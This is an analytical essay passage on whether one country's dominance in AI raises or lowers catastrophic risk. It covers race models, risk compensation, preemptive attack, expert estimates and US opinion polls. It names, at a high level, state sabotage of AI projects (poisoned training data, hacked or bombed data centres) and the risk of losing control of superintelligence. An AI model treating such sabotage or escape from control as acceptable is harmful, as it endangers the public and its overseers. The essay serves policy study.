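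Foreign competition is the hardest of these to dismiss if the coup happens in only one country. Other states could shelter exiles, publish what the regime censors and develop better technology. The regime would still face the outside pressure that Caplan thought such governments could not escape, unless it could conquer those states or pull so far ahead that they no longer mattered.

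## Does national dominance in AI lower or raise catastrophic risk?

A country far enough ahead in AI could ignore foreign competition. Some people still want the United States, or a coalition of democracies, to gain such a lead, because they expect someone to gain it and worry about who else it might be. Their critics think that trying to gain it could itself cause a catastrophe.

Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Nobody has built it, so both sides rely on theory, simplified models and comparisons with nuclear weapons.

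### The case for dominance

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for American dominance in AI. He expected superintelligence to bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", as Katzke and Futerman noted in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). He also feared that a dictatorship could use superintelligence to stay in power indefinitely, so he wanted the United States to develop it well before China.

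Part of Aschenbrenner's argument was that a country two years ahead of its rival can stop to fix a model that behaves strangely, while a country only a few weeks ahead can hardly do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. In his view, the United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

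Dario Amodei proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), more than a year before his dispute with the Pentagon. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and to share the benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union's collapse left the democracies without an equal rival. A coalition is probably safer than a single dominant country because its members could restrain one another, but only if each controls something the others need. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democracies, which would help give each member such leverage.

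Alex Karp's case is more about weapons than superintelligence. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska argued that Silicon Valley had lost its sense of purpose and should help defend the country that made its success possible. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on X. According to DW's *Palantir* (2026), the company declared in the summary that "the atomic age is ending" and that AI will replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence. It argued that adversaries will build AI weapons whatever Americans decide, so the only question is "who will build them and for what purpose", and it credited American power with an extraordinarily long peace. Cas Mudde, a Dutch scholar of populism, called the manifesto "Technofascism pure!" and read it as a call for an authoritarian United States to dominate the world.

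The passages DW quoted don't fully support Mudde's reading. The manifesto also calls for Germany and Japan to rearm, and a country that wanted to be irresistible would be unlikely to ask for that. But Karp's argument doesn't support dominance either. A country can deter an attack if the attacker would lose more than it gained. The United States and China deter each other today because neither could destroy all of the other's nuclear weapons in a first strike. If AI let one of them find all of the other's submarines and mobile launchers, the other would lose its deterrent. Karp's argument gives a reason to keep up with rivals, and perhaps to stay a little ahead, but a lead that rivals could not resist would end the mutual deterrence he wants to preserve.

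The strongest argument for national dominance is that it could keep a harsher regime from controlling superintelligence. Police in Xinjiang have already shown what a government can do with much weaker tools. If one country is bound to gain a decisive lead, it matters greatly which one. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by the United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, provided the United States remains a liberal democracy.

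### How a race affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race between teams to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing disaster.

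Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, and both know it. If enmity is 1, B would abandon every precaution to avoid losing, for a score of 0.6. To keep B from winning, A has to cut its safety level to 0.3 (0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6), so it wins but with a 70% chance of disaster.

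If enmity is only 0.5, A can choose a safety level of 0.6, for a score of 0.3. B could beat that only by cutting its own safety level below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If B lets A win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth about 0.3 to B, so it has no reason to cut corners, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, when the teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level is

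lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1.

This partly supports Aschenbrenner. At an enmity of 1, doubling A's lead from 0.3 to 0.6 would cut the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. But openly trying to dominate a rival may also make it more hostile. If A increased its lead from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 60%. A larger lead makes the race safer only if it grows proportionally more than enmity does.

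The next table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams before anyone knows who will be ahead, with μ set to 1.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

For example, if two teams' capabilities are random numbers from 0 to 1, the gap between them averages one-third. If enmity is 1 and both teams know both capabilities, the leader's average safety level is also one-third, so the chance of disaster is two-thirds. If they know neither capability, each team chooses a safety level of μ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, which here is 1 ÷ (1 × 2), or 0.5.

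With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80% if the teams know nothing about capabilities and 83% otherwise. This is a point in favour of dominance, because dominance would leave fewer serious competitors. The danger also falls as μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, rises. For two teams that know both capabilities, the chance of disaster drops from 67% to 42% if μ is 2.

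These percentages rest on invented values for capability and enmity, so they are not forecasts. The model also omits attacks between teams, binding agreements, and any harm that a successful winner might do to everyone else. The lack of agreements matters for the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because inspections would show rivals how close they are but might also let them agree to stop racing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way to avoid the worst outcomes.

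Katzke and Futerman raise a different problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. If AI improved slowly, rivals would see the leader pulling away and could copy its work or interfere, so a decisive lead probably requires very fast improvement. But fast improvement leaves little time to learn how to control the system. Suppose AI made research ten times faster. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace, which might be decisive, but the leader could pause for only about six months before its rival caught up.

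Governments competing for dominance in AI might accept enormous risks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials might tolerate a risk above 10% of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, when the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

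### When a bigger lead or better safety research fails to help

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that decide in each period whether to use a risky technology now or wait and learn more about it. They can also choose between a powerful version and a weaker one that they understand better. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so the country behind can catch up. A disaster harms both countries.

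How a country's lead in AI affects catastrophic risk depends on the country that is behind. If that country is far behind or only moderately hostile, it has little reason to gamble, and the shared risk rises if it catches up. If it is very hostile and not far behind, it may cut corners because that is its only chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a race, when the runner most tempted to cheat is slightly too far behind to win fairly.

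A modest American lead over China, which some people favour, could be dangerous. China is a capable rival with many AI researchers, and if it feared American dominance as much as some Americans fear China's, it might take dangerous risks to catch up. A much bigger lead could solve the problem, but the United States would have to go through the period of modest lead first.

Better safety technology can also raise the risk of disaster by making governments more willing to use powerful systems. For example, suppose a government chooses a modest system with a 5% risk of disaster over a powerful one with a 30% risk. Researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 15%. If the government now considers that acceptable and switches, the risk triples from 5% to 15%. Further research that cut the powerful system's risk to 3% would leave everyone safer than at the start.

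Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It is a reason to carry safety research far enough to reduce risk and to combine it with limits on what governments deploy, but not a good reason to do less of it. In their model, safety improvements begin to reduce risk sooner when rivals are very hostile, because such rivals are already willing to use dangerous versions of the technology.

### Attack by a rival and power for the winner

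Supporters of dominance believe that superintelligence would let its first owner overpower every other state. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival state that believed this too would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. It might use hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

They see three ways a country could avoid that danger. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then they wouldn't be racing. It might keep its progress secret, but a project of that size would be hard to hide because it would need a great deal of electricity, many chips and well-known researchers. Or its rivals might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Without good security, spies could steal the leader's work and erase its lead, but good security leaves attack as its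 rivals' remaining option.

History gives this argument only limited support. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union neither attacked it nor accepted its terms. American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but China tested a bomb in 1964. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would start a war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless computing project, especially while many politicians consider superintelligence science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

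Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, cite Iran's targeting of data centres with drones as an example of how one country can reduce another's AI capacity. Iran was responding to an attack, not trying to prevent superintelligence, so the example shows that such attacks are possible, but it is weak evidence of whether a country would start a war by attacking data centres.

Fear of a first strike could cause a nuclear war even without an attack on a data centre. A government that expected to lose its weapons in such a strike might let software make part of the launch decision. The Soviet Union built a system called "dead hand" for a similar purpose. Taiwan's position adds to the danger, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as Chinese territory.

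Even if the leading country avoided war and kept control of its AI, its own citizens could still be at risk. An advantage large enough to defeat foreign armies would probably also be enough to defeat domestic opponents, by the routes to a coup described earlier. Aschenbrenner hoped the American constitution's division of powers would guard against this. Katzke and Futerman reply that whoever controlled the project might no longer need to obey the other branches, and that a race would encourage officials to develop the system quickly and secretly, before the public had a say. American dominance would therefore be safest if the country set up checks on the project before it had the technology.

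### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2024 a congressional advisory commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals would not simply wait for an American victory, and that China could see such a project from space and would try to stop it.

They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a country would hold back from building superintelligence because it expected its rivals to sabotage the project. They could do so in increasingly forceful ways:

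1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data or the model, so that it performs poorly.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre or its power plant.
5. The rival threatens other targets or starts a wider conflict.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists by default because large AI projects are so hard to protect. Burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the project's total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still damage it. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that governments agree on what each kind of attack would mean, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, which could help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They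 see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that sabotaging AI projects could escalate into war. They also expect the balance to become less stable if countries learn to protect their projects from hackers and spies. The only remaining threat would then be a missile strike, which a nuclear-armed country could hardly ignore.

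Deciding when to attack would also be difficult. Satellites can count missile silos, but nobody can reliably measure from outside how close a model is to superintelligence, and even its developers may not know. A rival that waited for clear evidence might act too late, but acting early might start a conflict over a system that was never dangerous. Secret sabotage that only partly worked might also leave a powerful model with new faults that its developers didn't understand.

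The penalty under MAIM is also much smaller than under nuclear deterrence. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 points to a government, each attempt to build it uses resources worth 5 points, and rivals have a 90% chance of sabotaging it. An attempt still has an expected value of 10 − 5 = 5 points, so the government should try, and perhaps try again after each failure. A nuclear attack with the same 10% chance of gaining 100 points, but a 90% chance of losing 1,000 through retaliation, has an expected value of −890 points. MAIM therefore depends less on deterring governments than on repeatedly stopping them. It might delay superintelligence for some years, which is a benefit if governments use the time to reach an agreement.

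### Adding up the risks

Dominance could make an accident less likely but war and oppression more likely, so it helps to estimate the three risks separately. The figures below are invented. They are the chances of each kind of catastrophe over some fixed period, on the assumption that at most one happens, so they can be added.

| Catastrophe | Close race | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Accident with AI | 15% | 8% |
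| War | 3% | 5% |
| Lasting oppression | 2% | 6% |
| Total | 20% | 19% |

On these figures, dominance is slightly safer than a close race. It lowers the risk of an accident by 7 percentage points and raises the other two risks by a combined 6 points. But the close race would be safer if the risk of war under dominance were 7% instead of 5%, which would bring the total for dominance to 21%. It would also be safer if the rivals shared enough safety research to reduce their accident risk from 15% to 13%. Dominance by a coalition whose members restrained one another might be safer still. If the coalition halved the risk of oppression to 3%, the total for dominance would fall to 16%.

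The ranking also depends on how bad each outcome is. Someone who thinks lasting oppression is one and a half times as bad as the other catastrophes would score the close race at 21 and dominance at 22.

A government that tries for dominance may also fail. Suppose that an attempt has a 60% chance of success, which would bring the 19% risk in the table. If it fails, the country is back in a close race, but with a more suspicious rival, which raises the risk of war from 3% to 6% and the total risk to 23%. The overall risk of trying is then 0.6 × 19% + 0.4 × 23%, or 20.6%, which is higher than the risk in the original race.

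Nobody can estimate these risks to within a few percentage points, so a difference of one or two points is a poor reason to choose either policy. Governments would do better to look for measures that reduce one risk without raising the others. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to the alignment problem, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

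### Whether rivals could hold back together

Supporters of a race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
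|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 10 for each | 0 for us, 2 for the rival |
| We race | 2 for us, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. At 11%, both choices have an expected value of about 1.1. This threshold depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, the country would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were 12, racing would always be better, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they expect a race to bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy even for the winner. Someone who thinks the United States could win safely would set it higher.

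A cautious government could decide to build superintelligence even though it might kill everyone. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. If inspections persuaded it that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5%, it would wait.

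Much depends on whether inspectors could verify an agreement to halt AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary halt is unrealistic because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because large projects are hard to hide. Both views may be right, but for different periods. Inspectors can look for huge data centres today, but better algorithms could eventually let people build dangerous systems with ordinary equipment.

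The leading country could also offer to share other discoveries if its rival gives up one dangerous technology, a bargain modelled in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022). When the rewards for being first are high, this works only if the gap between the two countries is moderate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

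In 2026 some AI company leaders began to call for slower development. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei's position can be consistent with his earlier support for a democratic lead, because a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to slow down.

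President Trump was not willing to slow AI development. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that month, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" CBS News and the Associated Press reported that he said on 26 September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and soon afterwards vowed never to "stifle" AI. The voluntary White House accord he signed on 29 September doesn't require anyone to slow down.

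On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November. The incident channel could be useful if a data centre failed and its owner suspected sabotage, because officials could ask the other government about it before retaliating, but neither government agreed to limit the AI it builds.

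### The facts that divide the two sides

Supporters of dominance usually assume that China is racing for superintelligence. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expected competition between the leading AI powers to intensify. But Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that American-linked actors created and promoted almost all of that story. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a decisive race either, since it has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. However, public statements are weak evidence of whether a secret programme exists. Unexplained data centres or leading researchers who suddenly stopped publishing would be better evidence.

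The sides also disagree about whether the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If rivals could steal it or develop their own within months, the leader would gain little from winning, and other countries would have less reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts even superintelligence could defeat every measure a country might take to protect its nuclear weapons. If the advantage would be decisive, countries have more reason both to build superintelligence first and to attack a rival that is close to doing so, and anyone who relies on this claim has to accept both consequences.

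Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the leading country being willing to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment while pursuing "global AI dominance", and Trump's response to the calls for a slowdown supports their view. A later president might behave differently, but having a lead doesn't guarantee who will be in office when the country has to decide whether to use it.

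How hard AI is to control may matter most. If control is easy, the accident risk might be only 4% in a close race and 2% under dominance. With the other invented risks unchanged, the totals would be 9% and 13%. If control is extremely hard, the leader's few extra months would barely help. The accident risks might then be 60% and 55%, and the totals 65% and 66%. On these figures, dominance is safer only if control is hard enough to need extra time but easy enough for the leader to achieve before its rival catches up.

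## What experts and the public say

Nobody can measure how likely AI is to concentrate power to a catastrophic degree, so researchers have asked specialists to estimate it. Pollsters have instead asked the public what governments and companies should be allowed to do with AI.

### The Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks for the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway everyone else, and reading other people's reasons can reveal that someone has misunderstood a question. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

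For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). An expert who gave the levels 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points would produce a severity score of

(0.05 × 1) + (0.15 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.30 × 4) + (0.20 × 5) = 3.45

Power centralisation scored 3.47 on average, the fourth highest of the 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, so the four are nearly tied. When the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

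On average, the panel gave power centralisation an 18% chance (margin of error 12% to 25%) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. If they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk, the figure fell to 11%. One expert thought the risk was so persistent because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it. The panel also gave most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks in general to AI developers and governments, which are the organisations most likely to gain power from centralisation.

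The 18% covers more than the chance of a coup or a permanent dictatorship. The study's definition of power centralisation includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and its catastrophic level starts at a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or harm such as authoritarian lock-in. An expert who expected a costly rise in inequality could therefore give the same answer as one who expected a coup. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

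The choice of experts may also have raised the estimates. Experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people from its own database and on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them took part. The rest volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to take up this work and to answer a long survey about it. The experts also rated the severity only of risks they knew well, and they may have chosen to study those risks because they considered them serious. The question about top concerns avoids this last problem because every expert could choose from all 24 risks, and power centralisation still came second.

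Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the panel's 18%. Much of the gap may come from definitions, since the tournaments used thresholds as high as 800 million deaths. But specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI-enabled seizures of power, because none has happened. The panel's ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to what deserves attention, but its probability estimate is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

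### Surveillance

Americans' answers about surveillance depend heavily on how a question describes its purpose and targets. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March, "Do you support or oppose the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes?" They were almost evenly split, with 45% in support and 44% opposed.

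A month earlier, the polling company Morning Consult had surveyed 1,976 adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 54% considered AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous and a violation of privacy and civil liberties, while 30% considered it necessary for safety.

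The difference is greatest among Republicans. In Quinnipiac's poll, they supported surveillance "for security purposes" by 61% to 23%, but in the other survey they were slightly more likely to call mass surveillance too dangerous (45%) than necessary (40%). Quinnipiac's question included a reassuring purpose and did not specify whom the military would watch, so respondents could have pictured a foreign army when answering it and their own neighbours when answering the other survey.

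A survey of 1,251 likely voters between 6 and 8 March allows a closer comparison, because the same pollster asked about both foreign and domestic uses. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports that 53% opposed letting the government force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for military operations, and 66% opposed this when the purpose was to analyse citizens' data. Demand Progress campaigns against government surveillance, but its views cannot easily explain a 13-point gap between two of its own questions.

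People can dislike mass surveillance and still approve of a particular police tool. A November 2021 Pew survey found that 46% of Americans thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27% thought it would be bad and 27% were unsure. In a 2019 YouGov survey in Britain for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, about 70% of people supported police use of facial recognition in criminal investigations, but 55% wanted the government to restrict how police used it. Both surveys predate ELITE and London's fixed cameras, so opinion may have changed.

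None of these results shows what people think of a platform that joins health, driving and police records. The question about citizens' data comes closest, but someone might accept officials searching tax records for fraud and object to them searching clinic bills for an address. A useful poll would describe one such search and ask whether officials should need a warrant for it. In the ITIF survey, 46% wanted the government to use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a warrant.

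### Autonomous weapons

Quinnipiac University asked, "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" Overall, 51% opposed this and 36% supported it. Republicans supported it by 56% to 27%, and Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%.

The parties agreed in the ITIF survey, where 81% of each, and 79% of all adults, said a person should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. This is compatible with the Quinnipiac result, because software can propose a target for a person to approve, as Maven does. But "select" in Quinnipiac's question could mean either proposing a target or deciding to attack it, so the result does not show whether people object to Maven or only to a weapon that acts alone. The ITIF question does not cover how long the person should have to decide, which matters a great deal if each target gets only seconds.

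Only 21% of adults in the ITIF survey wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. Another 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them, so 70% accepted at least research. When a separate question mentioned enemies who might use such weapons against Americans, 71% agreed that the country should research and develop them even if it chose not to deploy them. Mentioning enemies seems to have made little difference, probably because most people already supported research.

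### Whether a company may refuse

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon prompted several polls within about two weeks. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked respondents to choose between letting the military use AI tools "any way it wants" and letting companies restrict military use. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) also offered a compromise option, and its second question described the dispute and named both sides.

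| Poll | Dates and sample in 2026 | Sided with the company | Sided with the military |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 25 February, 1,976 adults | 53% | 29% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 6–9 March, 1,563 adult citizens | 44% | 25% |
| Change Research, general question | 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | 42% | 17% |
| Change Research, naming Anthropic and Hegseth | 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | 47% | 31% |

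More people sided with the company than against it in every version of the question, but they were a majority only in ITIF's. ITIF's question gave bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples of what a company might do, which gave people a reason to support the restrictions. The Economist/YouGov question gave no examples, and 32% of respondents were not sure. In Change Research's first question, 23% chose a compromise. Without that option, some of them would presumably have sided with the military.

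Republicans' answers varied most between polls. In the ITIF survey, 43% supported Anthropic's right to set restrictions, compared with 24% in the Economist/YouGov poll (YouGov, 2026). When Change Research named Hegseth as Anthropic's opponent, 14% sided with the company. The wording probably explains part of this fall, and the timing may too. ITIF's survey took place before President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The other two came afterwards, when Republicans had a clearer signal from their party's leader.

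People can support a company's right to refuse without trusting companies. Only 14% of people in the ITIF survey named AI companies as the institution they trusted most to make decisions about AI, the same share as named the military. The most common choice was an independent scientific or ethics board, at 22%. Many people may support a company's right to refuse only because they want someone to be able to stop the government.

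### Racing China or slowing down

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% said so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). YouGov (2026) put the share at 63% in a survey of 1,559 adult citizens between 25 and 27 July. These answers do not show whether people would still want to slow down if China kept going.

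Polls that mention China can seem to contradict one another. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, which represents technology companies, surveyed 1,978 registered voters between 22 and 24 November 2025 and found that 69% would be concerned if "adversaries like China" were winning the AI race. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported on a poll of 1,001 registered voters between 12 and 15 December, in which about 80% chose a careful approach that managed potential risks over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

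Unlike the Fox question, the TechNet question let people express a worry without having to make a trade-off. Someone could be alarmed by a Chinese lead and still think rushing would be worse. The word "adversaries" may also have raised concern. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of adults conducted from 22 to 28 June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI.

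Naming China in a poll question may matter less than what alternative the question offers. Without mentioning a rival, the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll asked whether businesses should get AI right, even if that meant slower progress, or develop it quickly and risk mistakes. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% chose the slower option. Fox's figure was close, at 80%, but both questions made caution attractive by tying it to managing risks or avoiding mistakes. Pollsters could measure the effect of naming China more reliably by randomly splitting a sample in half and asking both halves the same question, with China named in only one version.

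*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of voters preferred stricter AI rules even if those rules might hand China the lead. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026. This is better evidence of support for caution than the Fox result because the question stated what the country might lose. Swartz did not publish the exact percentages with this finding, so it is unclear whether the majority was narrow or large. In March 2025, Change Research had also found that most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

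CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, reports that Americans want AI development to slow down but also think the United States must develop it faster than China. Many people apparently hold both views. Both goals could be met if China slowed down too, or if the United States was far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead. Critics of racing recommend a joint slowdown with inspections, and a poll that offered this option would show whether people would accept it.

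In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, surveyed 1,040 Americans. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The more popular option is presented as a safety measure, but enforcing it on China would require a great deal of American power. That makes it closer to Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety than to a pause that both countries accept.

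### What the public can judge

The public is often unsure of basic facts about the AI race. Pew Research Center found that 12% of Americans thought the United States was more advanced in AI, 36% said China, 18% said the two were equal and 33% were not sure. But Futurism reported that in a 15-country poll by the British firm Public First, 51% of Americans said their own country was leading and 24% said China was. Adding everyone who told Pew the countries were equal would raise the share choosing the United States only to 30%, so the rest of the gap must come from other differences between the polls, such as wording, timing or samples. Public First found that people in 11 of the 15 countries saw China as ahead, with the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam as the exceptions.

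People have even less information about classified military systems. In an Economist/YouGov poll, 22% said military use of AI tools would make the country safer, 25% said it would make the country less safe and 38% were not sure. Uncertainty is sensible, since the Pentagon has not published the records that would help people decide. In the ITIF survey, 75% said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. They may be right, but few of them can have seen test results for these systems.

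People can judge that a person should make the final decision to kill without seeing classified files, because the question is what a government may do in citizens' name. Agreement on this is broad, so a member of Congress who voted to require human authorisation, as the AI Guardrails Act would, could expect support from voters in both parties. But Congress may face little pressure to hold that vote. In the March Economist/YouGov poll, which did not list AI among the issues, 23% named inflation as their most important issue, while 6% named national security and 5% civil liberties.
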